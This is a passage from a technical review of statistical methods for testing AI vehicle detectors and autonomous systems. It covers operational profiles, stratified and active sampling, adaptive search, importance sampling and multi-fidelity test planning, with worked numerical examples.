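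Generators can, however, combine familiar features in unfamiliar ways. A generator trained on the public MSTAR data, for example, might well produce an image of a tank with open hatches at a shallow angle, a combination those data lack. But an open hatch reflects radar differently at different angles, so the generator would have to extrapolate how it looks at that one. Testers would need at least a few real images of that combination to check whether the extrapolation was accurate.

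A large public text-to-image model has been trained on images of many more conditions than any single weapons program has recorded, and it can probably generate a picture of a tank under a camouflage net in falling snow. It is much less likely to be able to show accurately how that scene looks through a particular infrared seeker.

### Starting from named factors

Most of these objections apply to factors that a model discovers without supervision. Testers can best answer them by starting with factors that operators and engineers have already named, and using the generator only to set them. The theorem about disentanglement doesn't rule this out, because labels supply the missing information. Testers can label a sample of images by lighting and range and train the generator to accept those labels as inputs. They can also find directions with the methods of Plumerault or Yang, or write the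 conditions into a text prompt. Then they measure the result independently, for example by checking that the truck has the intended size in pixels and that changing the light hasn't also changed its type.

The remaining latent variables can represent the scene. A tester might draw 200 random latent vectors and generate an image from each under four conditions (day or night, at short or long range), for a total of 800 images. The tester could then compare conditions within each scene, as testers do with altered photographs.

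People still have to check the images. In the ordinary region for MNIST, CIT4DNN produced 768 disagreements, which one person could inspect in about two hours at ten seconds each. Assessors should also inspect a random sample of the successes, without being told the intended label, because if the generator produces a tank instead of the intended truck and the detector labels it "truck", the test counts an error as a success. Testers also need a rule for images that nobody can recognize. Discarding them may remove the hardest night scenes and make darkness look less harmful than it is.

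Maryam and colleagues explain that a diffusion model's guidance scale controls how closely its images follow a text prompt. Raising the scale makes the images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. A tester who raises it to get reliable labels may therefore get a narrower range of scenes than the prompt suggests.

Unsupervised search can still suggest factors that the experts left out. Speth, Jasper and colleagues, in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search*, recommend adding it to expert-driven testing, and their method detected faults that they had planted in a model. If such a search found a cluster of truck images that a detector missed, an engineer might notice that a thin shadow crosses the hood in all of them. Testers could then park a real truck where a pylon casts a shadow across its hood and check whether the detector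 misses it.

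## How can test results be turned into an estimate of accuracy in the field?

A designed experiment often gives rare conditions as many runs as common ones, because that is a good way to compare them. Suppose testers try a vehicle detector on 100 images each in clear weather, haze and falling snow, and it is right on 98, 90 and 60 of them. The average over all 300 images is 82.7 percent, but a unit will see that accuracy only if a third of its images are clear, a third hazy and a third snowy. If 60 percent are clear, 30 percent hazy and 10 percent snowy, the detector's accuracy is

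0.6 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.918

The three weights are a simple *operational profile*, a list of the conditions or inputs expected in use and how often each occurs. The idea comes from software reliability, where Musa (1999), in slides for engineers, defines the profile as the full set of a program's functions with their probabilities. In an example from a telephone system, 18 percent of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17 percent are unanswered ones and 15 percent are fax calls. If testers pick test cases with these probabilities, the failure rate they observe estimates the rate users will experience. The National Research Council's 1998 panel also recommended testing software-intensive systems according to expected usage.

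A telephone company can list and count its operations, but nobody can list the images a camera will record, so testers have to use a profile over *strata*, non-overlapping groups such as the three kinds of weather. Weighting corrects only the mixture of strata. If all the snow images come from one airfield, the 60 percent is an estimate for snow at that airfield, whatever weight it gets.

### Dividing 300 labels among the strata

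Let *w*ₕ be the weight of stratum *h*, *p*ₕ the detector's true accuracy there, and *n*ₕ the number of randomly chosen images that people label, meaning that they record what each image really shows. The stratified estimate adds up each weight times the observed accuracy in that stratum. Its standard error is

√( Σ *w*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ )

The formula assumes that the strata contain many more images than people label. With a fixed total of *n* labels, the standard error is smallest under *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

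*n*ₕ = *n* × *w*ₕσₕ / Σ *w*ⱼσⱼ, where σₕ = √( *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) )

Testers should therefore label more images in strata that are common and where the detector's results vary most. In the example, σ is 0.14 in clear weather, 0.30 in haze and 0.49 in snow. A simple random sample of 300 field images would give a standard error of 0.016. Neyman allocation of the same 300 labels reduces it to 0.013. Simple random sampling would need about 450 labels to match that.

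The table compares three ways of dividing the 300 labels. The last column shows the standard error if the unit moves somewhere colder and the weights become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Division of labels | Clear, haze, snow | Standard error, expected weights | Standard error, colder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the weights | 180, 90, 30 | 0.0145 | 0.0458 |
| Equal | 100, 100, 100 | 0.0132 | 0.0262 |
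| Neyman | 113, 121, 66 | 0.0129 | 0.0314 |

The balanced design is almost as precise as the optimal division of runs for the expected weights, and more precise if those weights turn out to be wrong. So the error in the 82.7 percent figure comes from how the analyst averaged the results, and a program that has already run a balanced test can correct it afterwards. If some cells have no runs, the analyst can fill them with predictions from the fitted regression model, but the estimate then depends on that model's assumptions.

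Neyman allocation also requires knowing the accuracies that the test is meant to measure. Testers can guess them from earlier versions of the system or estimate them by first labeling a small pilot sample.

The weights may be a larger source of error than the sample. With the colder weights, the estimate falls from 0.918 to 0.766, although the detector hasn't changed. If analysts put 5 percentage points too much weight on clear weather and 5 too little on snow, the estimate is too high by 0.05 × (0.98 − 0.60) = 0.019, which is more than the standard error of 0.013. More labels won't reduce this error. Musa (1994) addressed the same problem in software testing in a conference paper, *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*.

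### Strata from inside the model

Differences between the three weather strata account for only 0.0125, or 17 percent, of the total variance of 0.0753 in whether the detector is right. Stratified sampling with labels in proportion to the weights removes only that part of the variance. Better strata would separate images that the detector nearly always gets right from those it often gets wrong.

The model's own confidence is an obvious choice for defining the strata. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, divided handwritten digits from MNIST into three strata. The 80 percent of images on which the network was most confident received a fifth of the labels, while the next 10 percent and the last 10 percent received two-fifths each. For three networks trained on correct data, the variance of the accuracy estimate was 20 to 38 percent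 of the variance under simple random sampling.

Then they trained networks on data in which two digits had swapped labels, such as 8s marked as 0s. The variance rose to about three to four times that of simple random sampling. These networks were confidently wrong about the swapped digits, so many of their errors fell in the stratum with the fewest labels. This is a serious weakness because testers most need a good estimate when the model doesn't suit the field.

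Li and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the test sample using the last hidden layer, which holds the network's internal description of an image just before it produces an answer. They divide each neuron's output range into 20 sections and record how often its outputs for the unlabeled field images fall in each. They start the sample with 30 random images and repeatedly add five more, each time picking from 300 random groups of five the one that brings the sample's distribution closest to that of the field images. The estimate is the network's unweighted average accuracy on the sample.

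In 20 experiments on digits, steering angles and ordinary photographs, the method's estimates had 37.5 to 70.8 percent of the variance of simple random sampling, so it needed about half as many labels for the same precision. It kept this advantage with the swapped labels, with part of the camera's view blocked, and at lower resolution.

Later comparisons were less favorable. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, ran the method on five pairs of networks and datasets with 200 labels each. It was 2.5 times as precise as random sampling on one pair and about equal on the other four. On the hardest dataset, its error stopped shrinking as they added labels, which suggests bias. Because the sample is chosen to resemble the field in one layer of a network rather than drawn at random, its average is not guaranteed to be right.

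### Looking for failures while estimating accuracy

A sample that represents the field contains few failures if the model is good, but engineers need failures to find out what is wrong. The 2021 study proposes DeepEST, a method that deliberately looks for failures. It picks the first image at random. For each later image, it chooses at random with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.8 it favors images for which the network's confidence is low or its internal response is unlike its responses to the training images.

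Failures are then too common in the sample, so the estimate has to correct for how each image was likely to enter it. Suppose there are *N* field images and DeepEST chose the newest with probability *q*. That step's estimate of the failure rate is

(1 / *N*) × (failures already found + *y* / *q*)

where *y* is 1 if the new image is a failure and 0 if not. A failure that had little chance of selection therefore counts for a lot. The final estimate averages the steps.

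Guerriero and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times with 200 labels. The table shows two versions of DeepEST, one using only the network's confidence and one combining confidence with distance from the training data. A relative precision of 2 means half the mean squared error of random sampling. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

| Network and images | Failures found, random | Failures found, confidence | Failures found, combined | Precision, confidence | Precision, combined |
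|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

With only 30 repetitions, precision ratios between about 0.5 and 2 could easily be due to chance. The larger differences suggest a tradeoff between finding failures and estimating accuracy precisely. The version that found the most failures was never more precise than random sampling and was much less precise on two pairs. The combined version found fewer failures but gave much better estimates for three of the five networks. The abstract's "from 5 to 30 times more mispredictions" describes the accurate networks. On the two least accurate networks, even the confidence version found only two to three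 times as many mispredictions as random sampling.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, compared eight sampling methods on 11 networks. Its stratified method sorts images into ten groups by confidence or another warning sign, and uses the spread of that sign within each group in place of the unknown σₕ. This method ranked among the three most precise in 22 of 24 comparisons, but simple random sampling did so in half of them. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, and statistical tests found no significant difference in precision among most of the methods.

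The methods differed much more clearly in how many failures they found. With 200 labels on the MNIST networks, random sampling found 15 failures on average, stratifying by confidence found 38, and choosing images in proportion to the network's uncertainty found 70. One method that selected images in two stages occasionally produced estimates that were far off. This happened when the sample included an image that the network had misclassified with high confidence. Such an image has a small chance of being selected, so it gets a very large weight when it is.

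### Active testing and automatic graders

*Active testing* relies on a second model to predict where the first will fail. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, train this second model, the surrogate, to estimate the right answer for every unlabeled image. They then choose images at random, with higher probability where the surrogate expects a larger loss, and can retrain it as labels arrive. If there are *N* images and *M* labels, and the *m*th choice had probability *q*, the result gets the weight

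*v* = 1 + (*N* − *M*) / (*N* − *m*) × ( 1 / ((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1 )

The weight *v* is 1 when all remaining images are equally likely to be selected. If the sample is a small part of the pool, an image with a tenth of that probability gets a weight of nearly 10. The weights remove the bias whatever the surrogate predicts, so a bad surrogate only makes the estimate noisier. This form of importance sampling also helps find rare failures.

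Active testing matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter of the labels on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing, and about half on CIFAR-100. The surrogate in these experiments was an ensemble of separately trained networks whose predictions were averaged. When Kossen and colleagues used the tested network itself as the surrogate, active testing did worse than random sampling in one experiment. A network's own predictions can't reveal the errors it makes with confidence, but a different model may disagree with it on those inputs.

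An automatic grader can also judge every image, with people correcting its average. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, do this within each stratum. Suppose a large model, too slow to fly on the aircraft, grades the detector's answers on 10,000 hazy images and marks 95 percent as right. People check 100 of the images. On those, the grader marked 94 as right and the people 90. The estimate for haze is

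0.95 + (0.90 − 0.94) = 0.91

The analyst can also give the grader less influence when its scores correlate poorly with people's judgments. The weighted sum over strata then gives the field estimate. Fisch and colleagues sorted examples into ten strata by the grader's score. For summaries written by a language model, 300 human ratings gave as narrow a confidence interval as 600 would have without the grader. The method also narrowed the interval for the share of spiral galaxies in a set of telescope images. The interval's coverage guarantee holds for large samples and assumes that the stratum weights are known.

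Much of the benefit seems to come from the strata. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, grouped images by the predicted chance that a classifier was right. This reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about ten on CIFAR-10 and five on photographs of cars, but did not reduce it on a set of frames from a 3D game environment. Correcting the estimate with predictions added little after stratification.

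Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the separate contributions more closely, on 19 question-answering systems and several sets of human preferences. With ten strata based on an automatic score, even the best possible linear correction would have reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent. Using the scores to divide the labels unequally among the strata cut the squared error by 49.5 percent for one question-answering system and raised it by 71.7 percent for another. In the second case, the automatic grader rated the answers in its top stratum as almost certain to be right, so that stratum got 5 labels instead of 25, but people accepted only 77 percent of those answers.

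When Liu and colleagues learned the division from a pilot sample and pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and a plain weighted average. This is a sensible default for perception models too, although their evidence comes from text.

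Researchers are still combining the methods. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add an automatic labeler to active testing and subtract from each measured loss the part that the labeler could have predicted. At the best setting, this multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a quarter, and 0.8 reduces it by nearly two-thirds. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) argues that earlier active testing is tied to classification, while language models mostly generate text. This limitation also matters for detectors that draw boxes around several vehicles, since they aren't plain classifiers either.

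All these methods estimate a model's accuracy on a pool of unlabeled images already collected, so they reduce the number of images people must label but not the number of flights. In a live test, labeling may take little work because the testers parked the trucks themselves and know where they are, and the sortie is the expensive part. The methods are more useful for footage from exercises or patrols, where cameras record far more than anyone can check.

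### Ten thousand frames from 100 passes

Such footage is less informative than the number of frames suggests. If a detector misses a truck in one video frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Suppose testers have *k* passes with *m* frames each, and let ρ now be the correlation between the detector's results on two frames of the same pass. The frames are worth

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 passes, 100 frames per pass and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 10,000 / 50.5, or about 198. At an accuracy of 0.918, an analyst who treated the frames as independent would report a standard error of 0.003, when the true figure is about 0.020.

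Recording more frames in each pass hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent frames can never exceed *k* / ρ, which is 200 here. Ten frames per pass would already be worth 182 independent frames. Doubling the number of passes to 200, with ten frames each, would raise that to 364. Analysts seldom know the correlation in advance, but they can avoid guessing it by resampling whole passes, instead of frames, when they calculate a confidence interval. This works only with a fair number of passes in each stratum.

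Correlation also limits how much the label-saving methods can reduce the error. Suppose testers label 300 random frames from this pool. The sampling error of 0.016 combines with the pool's own error of 0.020 to give a total of 0.025. Active testing that needs only a quarter as many labels for the same precision would halve the sampling error if testers still labeled 300 frames. But the total would fall only to 0.021, because the pool is itself a small sample of the field, and its error of 0.020 would remain even if testers labeled every frame.

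### When nobody knows the wartime profile

A telephone company can measure its profile and expect next month to look much the same. A military program has records of exercises, weather and past operations, but the next war may be fought somewhere else. The enemy can also change the profile. If it learns that the detector is poor in snow, it will move its trucks when it snows, and the 10 percent weight on snow will be too low.

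Guerriero and colleagues warned in 2021 that testing on a sample that imitates expected use tends to overestimate accuracy if conditions in the field change. DeepEST gives engineers more failures to learn from, but its estimate has the same problem because it also measures accuracy on the pool of images the testers had.

The simplest response is to report accuracy by stratum: 98 percent in clear weather, 90 in haze and 60 in snow, each with its own confidence interval. A commander can weight these figures to fit the coming operation, or decide not to rely on the detector when it snows. If it were used only in clear weather and haze, in the original proportions, it would be right 95 percent of the time. Gilmore's demand for characterization also supports reporting by stratum. But someone deciding whether to buy the system may need a single answer, which stratum results don't provide.

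A range of weights gives a better estimate. Suppose planners agree that snow could make up 5 to 50 percent of images, with clear weather twice as common as haze in the rest. Accuracy then ranges from 0.94 with the least snow to 0.78 with the most, before sampling error. Analysts can also calculate how much snow the detector can encounter and still meet its requirement. If the required accuracy is 0.85, snow must make up less than about 29 percent of the images. It is easier for officers and meteorologists to debate whether that is likely than to agree on an exact profile.

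The most cautious option is to use a lower bound on accuracy in the worst stratum. With 100 labels in snow, the one-sided 95 percent lower limit on accuracy in that stratum is about 0.52. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest member, so the detector should be right at least 52 percent of the time under any mixture of the three strata. This protects against an enemy who controls the weights, but it could lead a program to reject a system that would be useful nearly everywhere.

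An accuracy bound based on the worst stratum becomes more pessimistic as testers add strata. Suppose a detector has a true accuracy of 90 percent in each of 30 strata, and testers make ten runs per stratum. The probability that at least one stratum scores 70 percent or lower by chance is 89 percent. Worst-stratum bounds are therefore better suited to tests with a few strata and many runs in each.

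None of the three protects against a shift inside a stratum. If an enemy parks beside pylons in haze, accuracy can fall below the 90 percent that testers measured in haze, and even below the worst-stratum bound, although the stratum is the same.

A range of weights seems the most useful of the three for deciding whether to field a system, provided the stratum results accompany it. The worst-stratum bound makes more sense where a failure would be catastrophic or the enemy can easily create the conditions in that stratum.

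### After 300 runs without a failure

A good system may produce no failures in a test, and the ordinary standard error is then zero, which is wrong. In the DeepEST experiments, one network had a true accuracy of 99.05 percent, but 18 of 30 small random samples contained no errors and so gave an estimate of 100 percent. This is not surprising, because the probability of seeing no error in 50 images, the smallest sample size in the study, is 0.9905⁵⁰, or about 0.62.

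An upper bound is more informative. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

For 300 independent runs, the bound is about 1 percent. Three passes over each of 100 targets could count as only 100 independent runs, which would raise the bound to about 3 percent.

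The 1 percent bound also applies only to the profile from which testers drew the runs. With the original weights, about 30 of the 300 runs would be in snow, and 30 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 9.5 percent on the failure rate in snow. If half of the images in the next campaign show snow, the same results are consistent with an overall failure rate of almost 5 percent. Testers would need about 300 runs in snow without a failure to lower the bound for snow to 1 percent.

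## Can adaptive test selection find failures that a fixed design misses?

If a detector fails on one field image in a thousand, a random sample of 300 images will contain no failures about 74 percent of the time. A fixed design may do no better, because its planners choose every run before they see any results. In adaptive testing, the results so far determine which condition to try next. For example, a miss at long range in haze can lead to more runs under those conditions.

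The best run depends on the testers' goal. They may want to map performance across the operational space, as Gilmore did, to estimate how often the system will fail in the field, or to find failures that engineers can fix. A run in an unexplored region improves the map but may contribute little to the estimated failure rate if the condition rarely occurs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) also separates finding any failure from finding the most likely one.

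### Space-filling designs and Gaussian processes

A two-level factorial design puts every run at a corner of the operational space. A *space-filling* design also spreads runs through the interior, where a straight line could miss bends in the response. The Latin hypercube is a common type. For a 20-run test, planners divide each factor's range into 20 intervals and use each interval once. Twenty points along a diagonal would meet this rule but leave most of the space empty, so Miller (2023), in *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation*, recommends choosing a Latin hypercube that also scores well on a measure of spread, such as the distance between the two closest points.

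In memoranda from 2016 and 2017, the test director asked testers using simulations, which allow many runs, to sample the whole factor space, fit a metamodel and state the uncertainty of its predictions.

One such metamodel is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the response at an untested condition from the results at tested ones, with more influence for those nearby. Suppose testers have a single result, which differs from the expected average by *y*. In the version Moss and colleagues use, the predicted difference at a distance *d* from that run, and the standard deviation of the prediction, are

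prediction = *y* e^(−*d*/ℓ), standard deviation = *s* √(1 − e^(−2*d*/ℓ))

Here *s* is the typical variation of the response across the space, and ℓ sets how quickly the influence of a result fades with distance. At a distance of ℓ/10, the prediction keeps 90 percent of the difference, with a standard deviation of 0.43*s*. At a distance of ℓ, it keeps 37 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.93*s*. The metamodel shows where testers know little better than a fitted straight line does.

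Miller describes a 300-run simulation of paper airplanes of three designs, thrown at different speeds and angles. The distance flown has ridges and several peaks, which a typical D-optimal design would miss. Miller recommends Gaussian processes only when a simulation's output is continuous and the same inputs always give the same result. For noisy results, generalized additive models, which add up a smooth curve for each factor, are easier to interpret. A metamodel, which is a statistical model fitted to the simulation's results, can also reveal that the simulation behaves implausibly, but it can't replace the live data that US law requires in an operational test.

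The number of factors limits how finely any design can fill the space. Halving the spacing between points doubles the number of points along each axis, so with six factors it takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many runs.

*Do-AIQ* (Lian, Choi and colleagues, 2022) used a space-filling design with 14 factors to study an algorithm that finds mislabeled training images. The factors were properties of the training data and settings of the algorithm, not field conditions. The study tested 2,000 combinations of factor values, five times each. Even with only two levels per factor, 14 independent factors would have 16,384 combinations.

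### Choosing the next run

Adaptive testing tries to avoid filling the whole space at the same density. Most versions repeat a short loop:

1. Run a small initial design, often a space-filling one.
2. Fit a metamodel to all the results so far.
3. Score many untested conditions with a formula, the *acquisition function*, that reflects the purpose of the test.
4. Test a condition with a high score, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

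*Bayesian optimization* is this loop with a metamodel that states its own uncertainty. To look for large miss distances, testers might score each condition by

predicted miss distance + λ × standard deviation

Suppose the prediction is 8 m with a standard deviation of 1 m at condition A, and 5 m with a standard deviation of 4 m at condition B. With λ = 0.5, A scores 8.5 and B scores 7, so testers return to a condition they already expect to be bad. With λ = 2, A scores 10 and B scores 13, so they test B, where the prediction is less certain.

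Moss and colleagues applied the loop to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. In a flight simulator, they varied the angle of approach from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A run failed if the network did not find the runway. Each round had three runs: one where the metamodel was most uncertain, one near the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside a predicted failure region. All three were chosen with a preference for conditions likely to occur in real landings.

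After 999 runs, they estimated the probability of failure at 0.0058. The same number of random approaches would have produced about six failures, too few to show the shape of the failure region. The standard error of the estimated rate would have been 0.0024, about 40 percent of the rate.

The researchers calculated the estimate of 0.0058 from predicted outcomes rather than a count of failures. They used the metamodel to predict the outcome at each point of a 500-by-500 grid, then weighted the points by how often they assumed each condition would occur. The estimate could be wrong if the metamodel or the assumed frequencies are wrong, and nobody knows the detector's true failure rate. On artificial problems with known answers, the method gave more accurate estimates than random sampling with far fewer runs, but those problems had only two factors and at most three failure regions.

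Failures are much easier to find with only two factors. If a pocket of failures spans a tenth of each factor's range, it fills 1 percent of a two-factor space, and about ten of 999 evenly spread runs will land in it. With six factors, it fills one-millionth of the space, and the chance that any of the 999 runs lands in it is about 0.1 percent. Until one does, the metamodel has no failure to work from and can direct runs toward the pocket only if something else, such as falling confidence, points there.

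Adaptive search also depends on failures lying close together. *Adaptive random testing*, an older method that *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) builds on, assumes that failures form connected regions, so it follows a success with a test far away. This assumption seems reasonable for loss of detection at long range but is doubtful for the image networks described earlier, which failed at camera positions very close to ones where they succeeded. For those networks, a success is weak evidence about nearby positions, and a smooth metamodel would miss the failures between tested points.

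### Searching for the edge of good performance

Sometimes the most informative runs are those where a small change in conditions changes the outcome. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to find these *performance boundaries* in simulation, so that testers can use their few live runs there. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes an underwater vehicle approaching a narrow channel. Moving one obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's scale changed whether the vehicle hit an obstacle or avoided it and gave up on its destination.

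Engineers choose which parameters to vary and how to score a mission. The tool favors conditions that are far from earlier runs and where the predicted results vary a lot. It outputs pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes. According to Mullins's dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, naval test facilities used the tool to find what triggers unsafe behavior in underwater vehicles, and engineers used it to develop field tests.

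To see how chance affects the search, Mullins and colleagues simulated each of 40,000 five-parameter scenarios ten times. They then used artificial test functions with similar noise to compare the adaptive search with a Sobol design, a standard space-filling pattern. When the true boundary was sharp, the search placed more of its runs near it than the Sobol design did. This advantage shrank as noise widened the boundary, and at a standard deviation of 0.35 (the study tested 0 to 0.4), the search spread its runs much like the Sobol design.

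This problem can also affect a detector that always gives the same answer for the same image. If range and haze are the only parameters and the scene changes from run to run, differences between scenes will blur the boundary just as random noise does.

The choice of score also affects which pairs the search finds. When the score was success or failure, some pairs straddled a boundary only because navigation drift had carried the vehicle into a forbidden area, although it had made the same decisions in both runs. With continuous measures, such as the distance from a waypoint, the search found pairs more useful to an engineer, in which the vehicle made different decisions about when to head for its recovery point.

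### The most likely way to fail

A long simulated encounter contains many small random events, such as a gust, a sensor error or another pilot's turn. With enough bad luck at every step, almost any system will fail, so an unrestricted search may return failures that would never happen. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for likely failures. As *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains, the method selects disturbances that make the system fail using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves its choices by trial and error. The algorithm receives a higher reward when the disturbances are more probable.

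Suppose one collision requires a single gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another requires three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The second sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it receives the higher reward even though more has to go wrong. In the best-known application, Lee and colleagues searched for the most likely flight paths to a midair collision despite a prototype collision avoidance system on board. Engineers can use the results to start with the failure that pilots are most likely to encounter.

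The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total failure rate. If the most likely failure sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another 5,000 sequences each have a probability of 1 in a million, the others are together five times as likely as the first, so fixing only the first would leave most of the risk.

### Turning failures found into a failure rate

Testers who look for failures will find more of them than a crew would see in the field. Take the detector from the last section, which fails on 2 percent of images in clear weather, 10 percent in haze and 40 percent in snow. Suppose an adaptive search concentrates on snow:

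| | Clear | Haze | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of field images | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of 1,000 test images | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Expected failures in the test | 2 | 10 | 320 |
| Weight for each failure | 6 | 3 | 0.125 |

The test produces 332 failures, an apparent failure rate of 33 percent. The true field rate is 8.2 percent. *Importance sampling* corrects the count by giving every result a weight equal to its probability in the field divided by its probability in the test. For *n* runs, the estimate is

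(1 / *n*) Σ *yᵢ* × *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

where *yᵢ* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, *p* is the field probability of condition *xᵢ*, and *q* is the probability that the testers chose it. Here the weighted sum is 2 × 6 + 10 × 3 + 320 × 0.125 = 82, which gives the right rate of 0.082.

The correction requires knowing *q*, and *q* must be above zero wherever the system can fail. If testers always take the highest-scoring condition, the others have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. Testers can instead draw conditions at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. Moss and colleagues offer this as an option for systems whose failures are partly random.

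As with DeepEST, finding more failures can make the estimated rate less precise. In the example, one failure in clear weather counts as much as 48 in snow, and the standard error is 0.013, compared with 0.009 for 1,000 random field images. Importance sampling helps estimate a rate when failures are rare and testers know which conditions cause most of them.

Road traffic is such a case. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to challenge an automated one, concentrating the learning on the rare moments that matter for safety. Several of the same researchers built a fuller test around this idea in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated drivers mostly behave like real ones, but at critical moments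 the software picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous maneuvers more probable. If real drivers make a certain cut-in once in 10,000 chances and the simulated driver makes it once in 10, a crash that follows is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is one thousandth. The weight for a whole drive is the product of these ratios over all time steps.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies the method to Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers. The test also exposed a fault nobody had planned for, in which the car stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed it.

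A separate part of the study shows why raw failure counts mislead. The researchers tested the software on 14 basic driving tasks, and it passed six. It hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 percent of these trials. That is good evidence of a serious weakness, but it isn't the share of such pedestrians the car would hit in ordinary traffic, because the tests included extra cases in the riskier conditions.

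The weighting removes the bias from provoking crashes, but it does not correct errors in the simulated traffic. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. Liu, Wang and colleagues had adjusted those drivers' error rates to match crash records, which makes the agreement weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic. The match also doesn't show that simulated drivers react realistically to a car that stops for no reason in a roundabout.

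### Combining cheap and costly tests

An adaptive method can choose the kind of test to run next as well as the condition. *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (2018) ranks sources of evidence from lowest to highest fidelity as past data on similar vehicles, pure simulation, tests of a real car with virtual surroundings, and road tests. It proposes choosing the next test by weighing expected information against cost. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) uses simulators of different fidelity in a Bayesian search for failures of learned controllers.

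Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, at Purdue University and Virginia Tech, want to do something similar for defense programs. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), they point out that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers work in separate organizations, which makes it hard to combine their results. The National Research Council panel made much the same complaint in 1998. Seif and colleagues propose that developers share summaries of their test data, and that testers document how each test differs from field conditions and work out how its results relate to those of other tests.

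The method treats each requirement as a statement that is true with probability *P*. The uncertainty about it is the entropy

*H* = −*P* log₂ *P* − (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*)

which is 1 when *P* is 0.5 and approaches 0 as testers become sure that the system meets the requirement or fails it. For a single requirement that the system seems to meet, getting *H* below 0.1 means raising *P* to about 0.987. The planner picks the test that offers the best tradeoff between reducing entropy and adding cost, then updates *P* by Bayes' rule.

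The team tried this on a vehicle detector. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) reports what it took to get *H* below 0.1:

| Choice of tests | Number of tests | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, mostly low-fidelity | 17 | 1.61 |
| Highest fidelity only | 10 | 4.34 |
| Random | 12 | 3.07 |

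The adaptive plan needed more tests than a plan using only the best simulation, but took 63 percent less computing effort. The experiment shows that the selection method works as intended, but because all the tests were simulations, it doesn't show how much the method would save when the expensive test is a flight.

The larger difficulty is that cheap tests can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose a simulation is correct 80 percent of the time. Starting from *P* = 0.5, four passes raise *P* to 0.996 if their errors are independent. But if the simulated rain is too easy for the detector, all four passes will share that error, and *P* should hardly rise after the first. A program would have to estimate how strongly the errors are correlated, which again requires matched live runs.

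### Failures outside the search

A search can try only the conditions that its parameters can produce. Moss and colleagues kept their search feasible by varying angle and distance rather than the pixels of the image. If the detector fails when water reflects light from the runway, this search can't reveal the failure unless the simulator happens to render the reflection.

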